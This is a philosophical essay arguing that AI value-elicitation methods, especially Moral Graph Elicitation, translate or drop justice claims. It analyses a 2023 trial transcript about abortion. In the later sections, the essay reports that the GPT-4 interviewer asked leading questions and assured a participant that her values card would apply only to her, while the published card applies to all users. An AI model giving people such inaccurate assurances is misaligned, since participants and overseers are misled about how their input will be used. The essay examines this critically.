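# Whether filtering out ideological commitments removes justice claims and political convictions from AI value elicitation

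## What is filtered out, and what makes a claim one of justice

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people, by interview, survey or vote, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should care about. Researchers and AI companies have tried it because language models, the systems behind chatbots, now give advice on matters their users disagree about, such as abortion and how to raise children. Some methods filter what people say. The interviewer, human or machine, sets aside slogans, ideological positions and demands about what others should do, and looks for a personal value underneath. But claims about fairness, rights and distribution are also claims about other people and institutions, so this filter may remove them along with the slogans.

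### From public answers to an alignment target

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that training a model to do what its user wants is not enough. In one of their examples, a model that faithfully serves a political party's wish to win votes may, under pressure from rival campaigns, produce material so persuasive that it leaves everyone else worse off by wearing down the public's ability to judge what is true.

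Someone then has to decide what the model should serve instead, and this has mostly been the staff of a few companies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, paid workers compare a model's answers under instructions from company employees, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer the workers prefer. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this weak on legitimacy, which they say requires the people a model affects to recognise and endorse the values behind it. Asking the public is one way to earn that endorsement.

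They divide the work into three stages: eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into an alignment target, and training the model on it. An alignment target is a data structure, such as a list of principles or a graph of values, that developers turn into a training objective, the score the model is trained to raise. If a claim drops out before the target is complete, the model may still have learned about it from pretraining text, but nothing in the target will train the model to act on it.

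What belongs in the target depends on what counts as a value, and much of the field leaves that open. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. To show what can pass as a value when the term is undefined, Klingefjord and colleagues list statements that came out of an online consultation as shared values, including that the AI should be fun, that it should not give advice, and that it should rectify historical injustices and systemic biases. They think some of these look like policies and others like goals or vague aspirations, which is a fair criticism of the list. But the statement about historical injustices concerns what is owed to people whom others have wronged, and a sorting rule that treats it like the wish for a fun AI misses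 this.

### Slogans, positions and demands

Filtering addresses a real weakness. If an alignment target takes slogans at face value, the side that writes better slogans will have more influence over the model. Klingefjord and colleagues want a target that can withstand factional battles, and they worry in particular about well-meaning participants who defer to a slogan on an issue they have hardly thought about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later statement of the same research programme, lists capture by political slogans among the results of giving a model values as free text.

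The slogan "Defund the Police" expresses a political position without giving reasons for it. One person who chants it may want a smaller police budget, another may want no police at all, and a third may chant it because friends do.

An ideological position comes with an argument about how society should work. Edelman and colleagues describe a dispute in which one person holds that free speech matters because it makes truth-seeking and democratic deliberation possible, while another holds that human dignity and safety justify limits on harmful speech. Both people have reasons for their views and are not just reciting a formula. Edelman and colleagues use the example to defend such positions, because a system that records only how each group ranks free speech against moderation reduces a reasoned disagreement to a difference of taste. They also say they want better ways to represent shared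 norms and commitments to others, so they are not trying to remove politics. A view about how society should be arranged is a political conviction when a person holds it as their own and for reasons.

A person can demand that others do something without relying on a formula or a theory of society. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, Bill steals Alice's computer, and justice requires him to give it back. Alice can demand its return without having any opinion on property law.

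"Workers of the world, unite" combines all three, since it is a slogan, condenses a theory of society, and tells other people what to do. The objection to slogans is that people borrow them without thought, but this does not apply to Alice's demand or the considered defence of free speech. Setting aside demands on others requires a separate argument, such as the one the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave against counting what he called external preferences.

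### The marks of a justice claim

A justice claim is a claim about what other people or institutions owe someone: rights, fair treatment or a fair share. The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, gives the classic definition of justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". Someone must render what is due, so a justice claim is addressed to a person or institution that can comply or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts justice with gentler virtues such as charity and forgiveness, which people beg for rather than demand.

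In politics, a claim of justice is usually addressed to an institution. The American philosopher John Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions, and he applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, its main political and economic institutions as they work together. His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls stressed that it applies to the institutional background, to public law and statutes, and not to particular transactions or individual decisions. So an interviewer who asks people only about their own choices is asking about matters that, on Rawls's account, the difference principle does not govern. People's answers might still reflect the principle, for instance when they explain how they vote.

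The second mark of a justice claim is that it concerns what someone is owed. *The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg, 1970) illustrates this with Nowheresville, an imagined world much like ours except that nobody has rights. Its people are kinder than we are. They obey the law, give to charity, follow strict consciences and like to reward good work. But when two cars collide, neither driver has a grievance against the other, whoever was at fault, because drivers have a duty to obey the law but owe each other nothing. A servant whose master forgets to reward exceptional work has no grievance either, because the reward would have been a gift.

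Feinberg argued that Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. If Nip has a claim-right against Tuck, Tuck has a duty *because* something is due to Nip, so the right grounds the duty. Nip may press the claim, complain when Tuck ignores it, or release Tuck from the duty. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg described a right as a claim to something and against someone.

This gives a fairly sharp test for value elicitation. Suppose a participant says that the state owes disabled people access to public buildings, and the record reads "I care about being helpful to disabled people". The record keeps the kindness but omits everything that would give a wheelchair user grounds to complain. A citizen of Nowheresville, where nobody has rights, could hold the value as recorded.

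Many justice claims also compare shares. The survey *Distributive Justice* uses the term comparative fairness for one understanding of justice, on which people should all get the same proportion of what they are due. If one person gets a tenth, everyone else should too. Complaints about unequal pay often have this form. But a justice claim doesn't have to compare shares. Alice has a claim to her computer, and Bill has to return it even if she is richer than she deserves to be.

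Finally, the speaker means the claim to hold for people who do not accept it. Someone who says that landlords have no right to evict tenants without notice is talking above all about the landlords who think otherwise, whereas saying that one likes a quiet street does not imply that the neighbours should like it too. Others may typically enforce duties of justice, but there are exceptions. For example, parents ought to divide presents fairly among their children, but no one may force them to.

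This definition favours no political side and doesn't imply that a claim is correct. "Abortion is Murder" is a justice claim because it asserts a right of the unborn against everyone else, and so is the reply that a woman may decide for herself, which asserts a right against the state. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that "social justice", as a standard for distributing goods, was as meaningless as a "moral stone". But he still held that people must follow the rules of just conduct that make a market economy possible, and demanding that they do so is also a justice claim.

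### Two senses of "ideology"

Designers who want to keep politics out of an alignment target often say they want to keep out ideology, but the word is too ambiguous to be a good guide to what to filter. *Ideology* (Eagleton, 1991) opens with sixteen definitions in use at the time, several of them incompatible. The distinction that matters for a filter is between a neutral sense of the word and a critical one.

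In the neutral sense, an ideology is any outlook that justifies a social order, whether the existing one or a proposed replacement. Eagleton takes a version of this definition from the political philosopher Martin Seliger. Suffragettes campaigning for votes for women had an ideology in this sense, and so did the men who opposed them. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in a 1981 text reprinted in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994), describes a wider neutral sense that includes a group's beliefs, concepts, attitudes and even rituals. Every human group has an ideology in this wider sense, and saying so does not praise or criticize the group.

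To call a belief ideological in the critical sense is to say that something is wrong with it. Geuss separates three faults: the belief may be false, it may help to keep an oppressive power in place, or it may come from a discreditable motive that its holders are unaware of. A belief can have one of these faults without the others. As Eagleton points out, a ruling group can maintain its power with true statements, and it is a fallacy to call a belief false merely because of its discreditable origin. Under the most common critical definition, which ties ideology to the power of a dominant group, the suffragettes' beliefs were not ideological.

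A writer's choice between the critical and neutral senses of "ideology" usually reflects other views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) associates the critical sense with a commitment to impartiality, and the neutral sense with more openness to the idea that a partisan standpoint can have its own virtues. According to the survey essay *Theories of Ideology*, people who use the word critically tend to think that a reasonably just society would be better off without ideologies. The neutral use allows that complex and diverse societies may need them, in which case the sensible aim is to curb their worst tendencies.

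A filter built on the neutral sense is easy to apply, because the wording of a statement usually shows whether the speaker is arguing for a social arrangement. It is also even-handed, because the designers need not decide whose politics are deluded. But it catches nearly every justice claim about institutions, sound or unsound. Someone who says "Women should have the vote" is arguing for one political arrangement over another, which is close to how Klingefjord and colleagues define an ideological statement.

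A filter built on the critical sense of ideology would keep the suffragettes' claims, but applying it would require evidence that a transcript seldom contains. Eagleton holds that the same words can be ideological in one setting and not in another, depending on who says them to whom and for what purpose. Even "Have you put the cat out yet?" is ideological if it carries a sneer at the listener's class. Designers would have to judge which participants speak from delusion or in the service of power, and opponents in a political dispute are unlikely to trust anyone to make that judgment.

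The worst case is a filter that selects statements because they are ideological in the neutral sense, meaning that they argue for a social order, when the reason given for removing them is that ideology in the critical sense is false, borrowed or manipulative. A statement is no more likely to have these faults because it argues for a social order.

### Four ways to lose a claim

Suppose a participant says that the state owes hospitals in poor districts as much money per patient as hospitals in rich ones. This claim can be lost at several points before it becomes part of an alignment target.

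Exclusion is the simplest case, in which whoever runs the process discards the answer. In translation, the interviewer restates the answer as something else, perhaps "compassion for the sick". Narrowing keeps the subject but limits the claim to the speaker's own case, as in "when I choose a hospital, I look for one that treats its patients alike". In outvoting, the claim enters the process unchanged, but the organisers later drop it because too few of the other participants agree.

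Translation and narrowing are harder to notice than exclusion, because the participant reads a record of something they do care about and may approve it. Outvoting a claim doesn't misdescribe it, but it gives the decision to the people the claim may be against. This is hard on any minority with a grievance against the majority, though a public process needs some way of settling disagreements.

Defenders of these filters say they remove noise and manipulation and leave what people really care about, while critics say they remove people's political convictions.

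Such filters, or arguments for them, appear in AI development, environmental economics, political psychology and moral philosophy. In each field, we can ask what people said, what rule the designers or researchers applied, what resulted, and whether the claim of justice survived. It survived if readers of the result can still tell who owes what to whom, and if the claim still applies to people who reject it.

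## Moral Graph Elicitation: a filter built into the definition of a value

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a method for building an alignment target from interviews with the public. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute with a grant from OpenAI. A chatbot interviews each participant about their values, and participants then judge which of the collected values are wiser.

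When a participant answers with a slogan, Moral Graph Elicitation uses it to start an interview rather than excluding the person. Nearly every participant finishes with a recorded value. The main danger for a justice claim is therefore that it will be translated to fit the method's definition of a value.

### Values as things a person attends to

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy is a value here, because the chooser cherishes it, while the opening hours just make the dinner possible.

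In Moral Graph Elicitation, an attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

The aim is to remove ambiguity. Two people may both say they value honesty, but one watches for gaps in her evidence and the other for ways a listener could misunderstand him. MGE records these as two values. Klingefjord and colleagues say that "justice" also has too little substance to guide a model. That is fair when a participant says only "I value justice", but many justice claims are specific. "No tenant may lose her home without three months' notice" is more precise than "moments when the user's eyes light up with interest", a criterion from one of the method's own cards. The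 claim about notice doesn't count as a value because it concerns what landlords may do, while all three definitions concern the speaker's own choices.

### From a question to a moral graph

Each run starts from scenarios, which are questions a user might put to ChatGPT. The first trial used scenarios about abortion, a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons of the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The chatbot asks participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, which turns a view about society into a view about advice. Someone who thinks the state wrongs women by restricting abortion has to say how a chatbot should talk to one woman. The designers pick the scenarios, and one about drafting a rent law would leave more room for claims about institutions.

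The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and has four questioning strategies. It usually begins by asking what participants pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value they named. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the slogan or rule is meant to make possible. If they get stuck, it can ask for a story from their own lives, or ask about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

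Asking for the good behind a rule is risky for a justice claim, because it treats the rule as a means. Someone may believe that a family has a right to stay in its home whether or not any further good comes of it. If they name a further good anyway, such as safety, the interview continues about safety. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the first trial, concedes in a footnote that there is not always a value beneath a rule. When there isn't, it says, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The resulting card may then have no connection to what the participant first said.

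The request for a personal story narrows the justice claims participants can make, because it suits people who have had choices to make, and victims of injustice often had few. A landlord can describe how he decided whether to evict a tenant, but the tenant can mostly describe what happened to her. The question about admired people leaves more room for political convictions, since a participant may admire a union organiser or a civil rights lawyer. Even then, the chatbot asks what the lawyer paid attention to, not what she demanded of the court.

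Once the chatbot has some criteria, it checks that they are constitutive. Fair dealing should pass, because many people think it belongs to a good life. Claims to money and other material things may be less likely to pass. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as their example of an instrumental criterion that elicitation should exclude. A cleaner who says her employer owes her a larger share of what the firm earns has a different concern from someone who wants to get rich, but the check only tests whether a criterion is a means to something else, and wages usually are.

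A second prompt then turns the criteria into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. The participant can edit the card until satisfied, a safeguard that lets a persistent participant put a claim back in. But the list matters most, so a claim that survives only in the title counts for less. In a talk in July 2024, Klingefjord told his audience that they could ignore the title and description, which a model generates.

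Participants may also approve a card that misses their point. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a 2023 post that proposes the method under an earlier name, warns of "leading the witness". The chatbot might show people inspiring cards that don't represent their true position, or even give them false values that serve whoever runs the system.

The software then merges duplicate cards. Before showing participants their new card, it looks for earlier cards with similar attentional policies, ignoring titles and summaries. A language model then judges whether two cards express the same value. They do if people following either card's policies would attend to exactly the same things, and if each card's writer would feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If the cards match, the participant sees the earlier one and says how well it fits.

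The first condition compares only what people attend to, not what they conclude. A tenant and a landlord might both attend to signs that a family is in distress, yet disagree about whether the family may stay. The second condition should keep their cards separate if the disagreement matters to them. But a language model has to guess how they would feel, and participants judge the older card without having seen their own.

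To connect the cards, GPT-4 writes short stories about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. It first works out what both values were "really about" and what the person has learned. Participants read three stories each and say whether the person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the software draws an edge between the two cards. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, it drops the edge if a substantial minority sees the change as going the other way, or if the answers are too scattered.

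These stories work well for the parenting scenario, where it is believable that a father who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was after his son's achievement all along. They are more troubling when one value involves a claim against somebody. For a card about standing up for tenants and a card about keeping the peace between neighbours, the shared concern might be "a stable home", and the story would show a campaigner who learns to seek compromise. A reader may well think her wiser, which on the method's definition means that she no longer needs her old value. But she still needs it if the landlord was in the wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that this needs more research.

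Finally, PageRank ranks the cards within each context. Google's founders devised this algorithm to rank web pages by the links between them. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A, the first vote also helps D. In this way, a card that few people wrote can rise to the top.

The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that this will favour marginalised people, such as those without bank accounts or health insurance, because they notice things that others overlook. It might, and a model may well learn something from an uninsured patient's card that a simple majority vote would miss. But the card rises in the ranking only if other people find it insightful. In the training procedure that Klingefjord and colleagues sketch, developers would take the highest-ranked value for each context, so a low-ranked card would stay visible in the graph without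 shaping the model, and the patient would come close to being outvoted.

### The argument from the definition of ideology

Klingefjord and colleagues say an advantage of values cards is that they avoid ideological statements. Combined with their definition of such statements, this gives reason to think the method removes claims about just institutions.

1. A statement is ideological if it "aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another".
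2. A claim about just institutions gives people's rights or fair shares as a reason for one arrangement over another.
3. So a claim about just institutions is ideological, however well the speaker has thought it through.
4. MGE does not record ideological statements as values. The chatbot asks about the participant's own choices until it can write down criteria.
5. So a claim about just institutions does not enter the moral graph as a claim.

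The second premise covers only claims about institutions, and Alice is not arguing for a social order when she wants Bill to return her computer. Her demand would still not appear on a card as a demand, because it concerns Bill's conduct rather than a criterion she uses in her own choices.

Her case suggests an objection to the fourth premise: the definition of ideology does little in the procedure itself. Klingefjord and colleagues use it to explain what the cards avoid and to score how ideological people's first answers were, and the chatbot can ask about personal choices without first labeling a statement. The objection is correct, but it isn't enough to defend the claim, because even without the definition of ideology, the definition of a value would still turn "the state owes tenants protection" into something the speaker attends to.

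The definition also fits slogans less well than one would expect, because a person who chants "Defund the Police" isn't justifying anything. Read strictly, it better describes someone who spends ten minutes explaining why the money should go to mental health teams, since that person is justifying one arrangement over another, even though the designers' complaint is about slogans.

That complaint concerns where a statement comes from and whose interests it serves. Klingefjord and colleagues mention rousing speeches and social pressure as well as unthinking deference to slogans, and Edelman and colleagues add lobbying, tribal affiliation and signalling. All of these make a statement ideological in the critical sense of the word, but the definition is neutral. The complaint follows from the definition only if people who argue for a social arrangement are mostly repeating what others told them.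 Whether they are is an empirical question that political psychologists have studied.

In its report on the first trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute says that a marketing campaign for a slogan, an aspirational vision or a new social norm is unlikely to make it into the graph, and counts this as protection against manipulation. But some new norms are improvements. Edelman and colleagues cite the rejection of slavery as moral progress, and criticise preference-based models for representing it as an arbitrary change of taste. "No one may own another person" was once a new social norm in slave-holding societies, and it is plainly a claim that one social order is better than another. An abolitionist in an MGE interview might have ended up with a card about seeing the humanity in everyone, and a slave owner who thought himself kind could have approved the same card.

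### A ban on winter evictions

The following example is invented, not taken from the trial. A landlord tells ChatGPT that a family is behind on the rent and asks how to get them out before Christmas. When the interviewer asks what ChatGPT should consider, a participant answers, "Landlords should not be allowed to evict families in winter."

The chatbot asks what good thing this rule would make possible, and she says that no child should sleep in a car in January. When it asks about a time she acted on this, she says she once took in a neighbour's family for six weeks, and remembers watching whether the children were warm and the parents felt ashamed. She agrees that noticing such things is part of the life she wants to lead. A likely card reads as follows.

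> **Shelter in Hard Times**
>
> ChatGPT should help the user see what losing a home would mean for a family.
>
> - SIGNS that children are cold, frightened or unsafe
> - OPPORTUNITIES to give a family time to find another place
> - WAYS of helping that let people keep their dignity

She might well approve it, since she does care about all of this.

| What she said or implied | What the card holds |
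|---|---|
| A family needs shelter in winter | Kept, in more detail |
| Landlords must not evict | Lost: giving the family time is an opportunity for the user |
| The law should forbid it | Lost |
| An evicted family has grounds to complain | Lost |
| The rule binds landlords who reject it | Lost |

Her original sentence gives a model little idea of how to talk to the landlord, whereas a model that follows the card might persuade him to wait until spring. But the card replaces a duty that applies to all landlords with an appeal to kindness that only works on those who listen. It gives the model no guidance if the family asks whether he is wronging them, or if a city councillor wants help comparing two housing laws.

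A participant who knows what she wants could do better by saying that when she votes on housing, she looks for laws that protect people without bargaining power. Voting is a choice, so the card could list "IMBALANCES of power between people who own homes and people who need them". A model given this card would at least identify the imbalance, but nothing on the card would indicate that owners owe their tenants anything, let alone that the state should require payment or restraint from them. MGE can record that someone is sensitive to injustice, but it has no field for who must correct it.

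### The designers' replies

One defence of the filter is that chatbots don't make laws. Klingefjord and colleagues present their work as a complement to law, and many people would object to a chatbot that campaigned for a housing bill while answering a landlord's question. This defence is fairly convincing for personal advice. But the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* also proposes moral graphs for collective decisions, and suggests that a map of a community's values could guide the allocation of resources and replace markets and bureaucracies in allocating labour. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives, equipped with structured models of people's values, that negotiate limits on infrastructure projects in real time. Systems used to decide who gets what need information about what people think they are entitled to.

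In an appendix note on ideology, Klingefjord and colleagues say we can distinguish a person's stance from the values that led to it, if there are any. For example, a person may hold that flat organisations are right and hierarchies wrong because she values "hearing out the disempowered", or because she values efficiency and agrees with Hayek that large hierarchies waste it. She may also hold it because of peer pressure, or because she likes sharing a cause with others.

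We can distinguish the value from the political position, but that is no reason to record only one. A manager can hear out the disempowered by listening carefully to his employees' complaints, yet deny that they should have a vote on anything. A supporter of flat organisations wants them to have that vote. Her value explains her position, but someone can hold the value without the position. The appendix also leaves out a common case, in which she thinks that nobody may exercise power over others without answering to them. This is a principle about what people with power owe to everyone else, rather than peer pressure or a criterion for her own choices, and it may matter to her as much as anything on a values card.

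The most direct answer comes from the section "When Not to Use It" in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 post. The section describes two uses of democracy. A group can pool its wisdom to find an outcome that suits everyone, or it can decide who should win and who should lose, for example when the masses need to stop their rulers. The institute says its process is for the first use and filters out the second at several stages. The interview is supposed to remove collective goals and keep only collective values. The screen for wise values discourages people from promoting their own or their group's interests, and the comparison of values assumes there is a balance everyone can accept.

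This candid statement largely supports the suspicion that the filter removes justice claims. Ending winter evictions, for example, is a collective goal that would leave landlords worse off. The institute calls the filtering acceptable if most problems have win-win solutions. But whether someone loses is a poor guide to whether a claim belongs in the process. If Bill returns a computer he stole from Alice, he ends up worse off, but few people would exclude her claim for that reason.

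The institute does want the process to resist misuse by the powerful against the powerless and by majorities against minorities. It expects conflicts of interest to show up as cycles in the graph, because each group will declare its own value the wiser one. It proposes to remove the edges in these cycles and erase the related votes, ideally leaving the dispute to another procedure. Klingefjord et al. (2024) repeat the point under the heading "Hard Power" and acknowledge that the process cannot resolve such cycles. They suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

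Relying on cycles has two problems. First, the test comes after the interviews. By then tenants and landlords have cards about shelter, dignity and responsibility, which hardly conflict, so the edges between them may form no cycle even though the two sides still disagree about eviction. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their trial. That could mean that participants had few irreconcilable conflicts or that the interviews had already removed them, and it is impossible to tell which from the graph alone. Second, erasing votes treats both sides equally only within the graph, since the landlord can still evict the tenant.

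Personalised models would not help much either. A tenant's model might reflect her view that winter evictions are wrong, but her claim is against the landlord, and his model would reflect his values. Voting would at least put the claim to everyone, with the usual risk that the majority overrides minorities.

### "White supremacy" and "protecting my community"

In the 2023 post, the Meaning Alignment Institute also lists "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as "bad values", which its definition does not count as values. When a participant expresses one, the chatbot looks for a motive that others can relate to, such as "protecting my community" or "taking agency over my situation", and the participant agrees that this is what really mattered.

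The filter is appealing because it lets a white supremacist be heard while keeping his demand for a racial hierarchy out of the training target. But a Black participant who says that the police must stop treating his neighbours as suspects is also arguing for one social arrangement over another. The chatbot may ask him what good the change would make possible, and he may end up with "protecting my community", as the white supremacist did. If their attentional policies are close enough, the software could merge the two cards.

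So the definition treats a claim to dominate others the same way as a claim against domination. The effects differ, because the first man has lost a demand to rule over others, while the second has lost a demand for equal treatment. The card they might share leaves out what they disagreed about, which was who belongs to the community and whom it needs protection from.

The designers could reply that a filter which spared only the just claims would need a judge whom all sides trust. That is a serious difficulty, but the institute has already judged this case by calling white supremacy a bad value. It could record both statements and openly reject the supremacist's for denying other people equal standing, which would let people dispute the rejection. The current filter instead removes the supremacist's demand because of its form, and his opponent's demand has the same form.

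### Separate models for norms

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues again described MGE as filtering out ideological slogans to reveal the criteria underneath, and a footnote adds that it excludes preferences that come from ideological affiliation. But they also say that "Abolish the Police" may be either a badge of tribal loyalty or shorthand for a complex position on resource allocation, community safety or child welfare. A position on resource allocation is a claim about who should get what. So by their own account, there can be a justice claim between the slogan and the personal value, and an interviewer looking for the value will skip it.

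Edelman and colleagues respond by modelling norms separately from values. Values are what people care about, and norms are shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. One of their proposals for norms is contractualist reasoning, which draws on the idea that a principle is valid if nobody could reasonably reject it. An AI agent would simulate what the people affected would agree to if they bargained, and consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In their content moderation example, a moderator that bans minority users for reclaiming a slur is enforcing its rule in a way it could not justify to those users.

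This suits justice claims much better than a values card does. On winter evictions, the agent could ask whether a family could reasonably reject a rule that lets landlords evict in January, and whether landlords could reasonably reject a rule that stops them. The result would be a norm about who owes what to whom. It would also apply to landlords who disagree, because the test is what they could reasonably reject, not what they actually reject. If a target included such norms alongside values, it would matter less that MGE leaves them out.

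However, the agent in this proposal simulates the bargaining, so no member of the public can make a claim to it. Another proposal has agents learn norms by watching groups for behavior that individual desires don't explain. This may work for rules that people already follow, such as queueing. But in a town where landlords evict in winter and the courts let them, an agent would probably learn that winter evictions are allowed. People who think this is unjust object to the norm itself, and the agent would see little sign of their objection until they had begun to change how people act.

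Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a family of approaches that use structured representations of values and norms. They describe these approaches as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. To show how the public could be asked, they use MGE, which records values. The participant who wanted a ban on winter evictions would leave the MGE interview with her card about shelter, and Edelman and colleagues describe no second interview in which she could say what landlords owe.

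## The 2023 trial: an abortion interview and what 500 participants reported

The interview about winter evictions is invented, but Klingefjord and colleagues have published a complete transcript of a real interview about abortion, from the first trial of Moral Graph Elicitation in 2023. The participant begins with a claim about what a pregnant girl owes her unborn child, and readers can see the points where that claim disappears from the conversation.

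Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that finds paid research participants, as a representative sample of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of the three questions, about abortion, a boy's homework or the weapons of the 6 January rioters. In the abortion question, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT what she should do. Half the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes. The trial produced a moral graph with 85 values and 100 edges.

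None of these questions is about distribution, meaning who should pay for what or how large anyone's share should be, so the trial can't show how a claim to fair wages or affordable housing would fare. The weapons question is a request for facts, and the homework question concerns a single household. Only the abortion question centres on a dispute about rights, between those who assert a right of the unborn and those who assert a right of the woman.

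### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

The chatbot opens with the girl's question and asks what ChatGPT should consider in its response. The participant, a Christian woman, answers that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She writes that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and she tells the girl, "You would be committing murder." Murder is a wrong done to someone, so she is saying what the girl owes the child, and the pain and the soul are her reasons for thinking that the child has a claim.

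The chatbot replies that she seems to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings. It doesn't mention the pain, the soul or the murder. Then it asks for a personal story about a decision she based on these values.

She instead argues that God says "Thou shalt not kill" and never exempted babies from this law, although people in ancient times already had ways to abort them. She may have picked up the argument at church, but it is more than a slogan, because it answers the objection that the commandment was never about abortion. The chatbot thanks her for her personal perspective and asks again about a difficult decision in which her faith guided her.

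This time she tells a story from college, when she once thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. When the chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she looks back, she says she has matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot had asked for a time when her faith guided her, but she described a time when it didn't. She seems to regret that she was ready to put herself before someone else. The chatbot suggests that part of what she values is "the process of maturation and reflection".

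In her next message she comes close to her original claim. She says she thinks of how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself, and that at the time she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. "Others" may well include the child, and one more question would have settled it. Instead, the chatbot adds the feelings of others to a list with her own fear and worry, and asks whether attending to these things helps her find the right path. She says it does if she remembers to look to the Bible. The chatbot then asks two leading questions: whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions, and whether it makes her more aligned with her values. She says yes to both in almost the same words.

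The chatbot now presents a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. Its four criteria are feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations in which the beliefs guide a user's decisions. The card contains no reference to a child or to killing, and the earlier reference to the feelings of others is gone.

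The card clearly translates a duty to a child into loyalty to a religion. A defender could fairly answer that obedience to God may be her underlying value, and the ban on abortion one of its applications, since she appealed to God from her first message on. But the card would still misstate that value. She follows the Bible because she thinks it is true, and that gives her no reason to want other people to follow whatever scripture they happen to have.

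### One model for everyone

She makes the same point herself. She agrees with the card ("Yes exactly"), but only if the person is a Christian. She believes that other religions are false and that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to theirs would violate her own faith.

The chatbot assures her that the card is specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It says ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of users of other faiths, and asks whether she would be satisfied with the card on that understanding. She answers "No", because she cannot encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asks whether the card is accurate for her own interactions with ChatGPT alone. She answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value.

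In its October 2023 report on this trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes its goal as "one fine-tuned model" that works for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. It hopes such a model will help prevent differently tuned models from proliferating. A card that governed only ChatGPT's conversations with this woman would not serve that goal. The chatbot had also begun by asking her about other people's conversations, specifically how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's.

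The assurance is partly true. The moral graph ties values to contexts, so developers would use a card about religion mostly where religion comes up, and no card would guide every conversation. GPT-4 also wrote the assurance during the chat, and the designers may never have intended it. But the participant twice objected to her card being used for other people, and each time the chatbot answered that the card was about her.

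She agreed to a version of the card limited to Christians, but the version published in the graph refers to "the user" and doesn't mention Christians. A model that followed the published card would help a Muslim adhere to Islam, which she had said she could not encourage. It would also help a girl whose church accepts abortion to follow that teaching and have one, which the participant calls murder.

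One interview out of 500 can't show how often this happened. It is also an extreme case, since the software rated her first message the most ideological of all the answers to the abortion question. But it is fair to judge the method by this interview, because Klingefjord and colleagues chose to publish it as an example of the process working and say the process captured even this participant's constitutive attentional policies.

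### "Faith-anchored personal growth"

The card ended up in the graph's branch on religion. The winning value there is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which participants widely judged to be wiser. Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues regard "Religious Adherence" as much less ideological than the woman's first message, and the winning value as a further improvement.

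Each step also moves further from the child. "Religious Adherence" at least refers the girl to a religion with definite teachings, which in many churches include a ban on abortion. "Faith-anchored personal growth" refers her to her own conscience, which may allow it. People who believe that abortion kills a child can't regard this as neutral. Nobody would advise a man thinking of poisoning his neighbour to explore his personal relationship with his faith, because the neighbour has a right to live whatever the man believes. Treating abortion as a matter of conscience assumes that it has no such victim, which is what the two sides disagree about.

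The assumption may be correct, and many religious people share it, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't argue for it. They say that conflicts between values are often illusory, mainly because one of the supposed values is really something else, such as an ideological slogan. But the conflict over abortion remains without the slogans. After 15 minutes of questions, this participant still believed that the unborn child has a right to live, while the winning card leaves the decision to the girl.

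When Edelman and colleagues retell the abortion case, they write that people who wanted a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, on reflection, to attend to other things, such as chances to consult trusted mentors and ways for the girl to connect her choice to her faith and conscience. The woman in the transcript mentions neither mentors nor conscience. She had gone from being pro-choice to opposing abortion through her own reflection, and when she reflected in the interview, she returned to the Bible. Other participants may have fitted the description better.

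### "Her body, her choice"

The Meaning Alignment Institute gives a short illustration, but no transcript, for the other side of the dispute. It suggests that behind the slogan "Her body, her choice" there may be a value about acknowledging that people have to live with their decisions.

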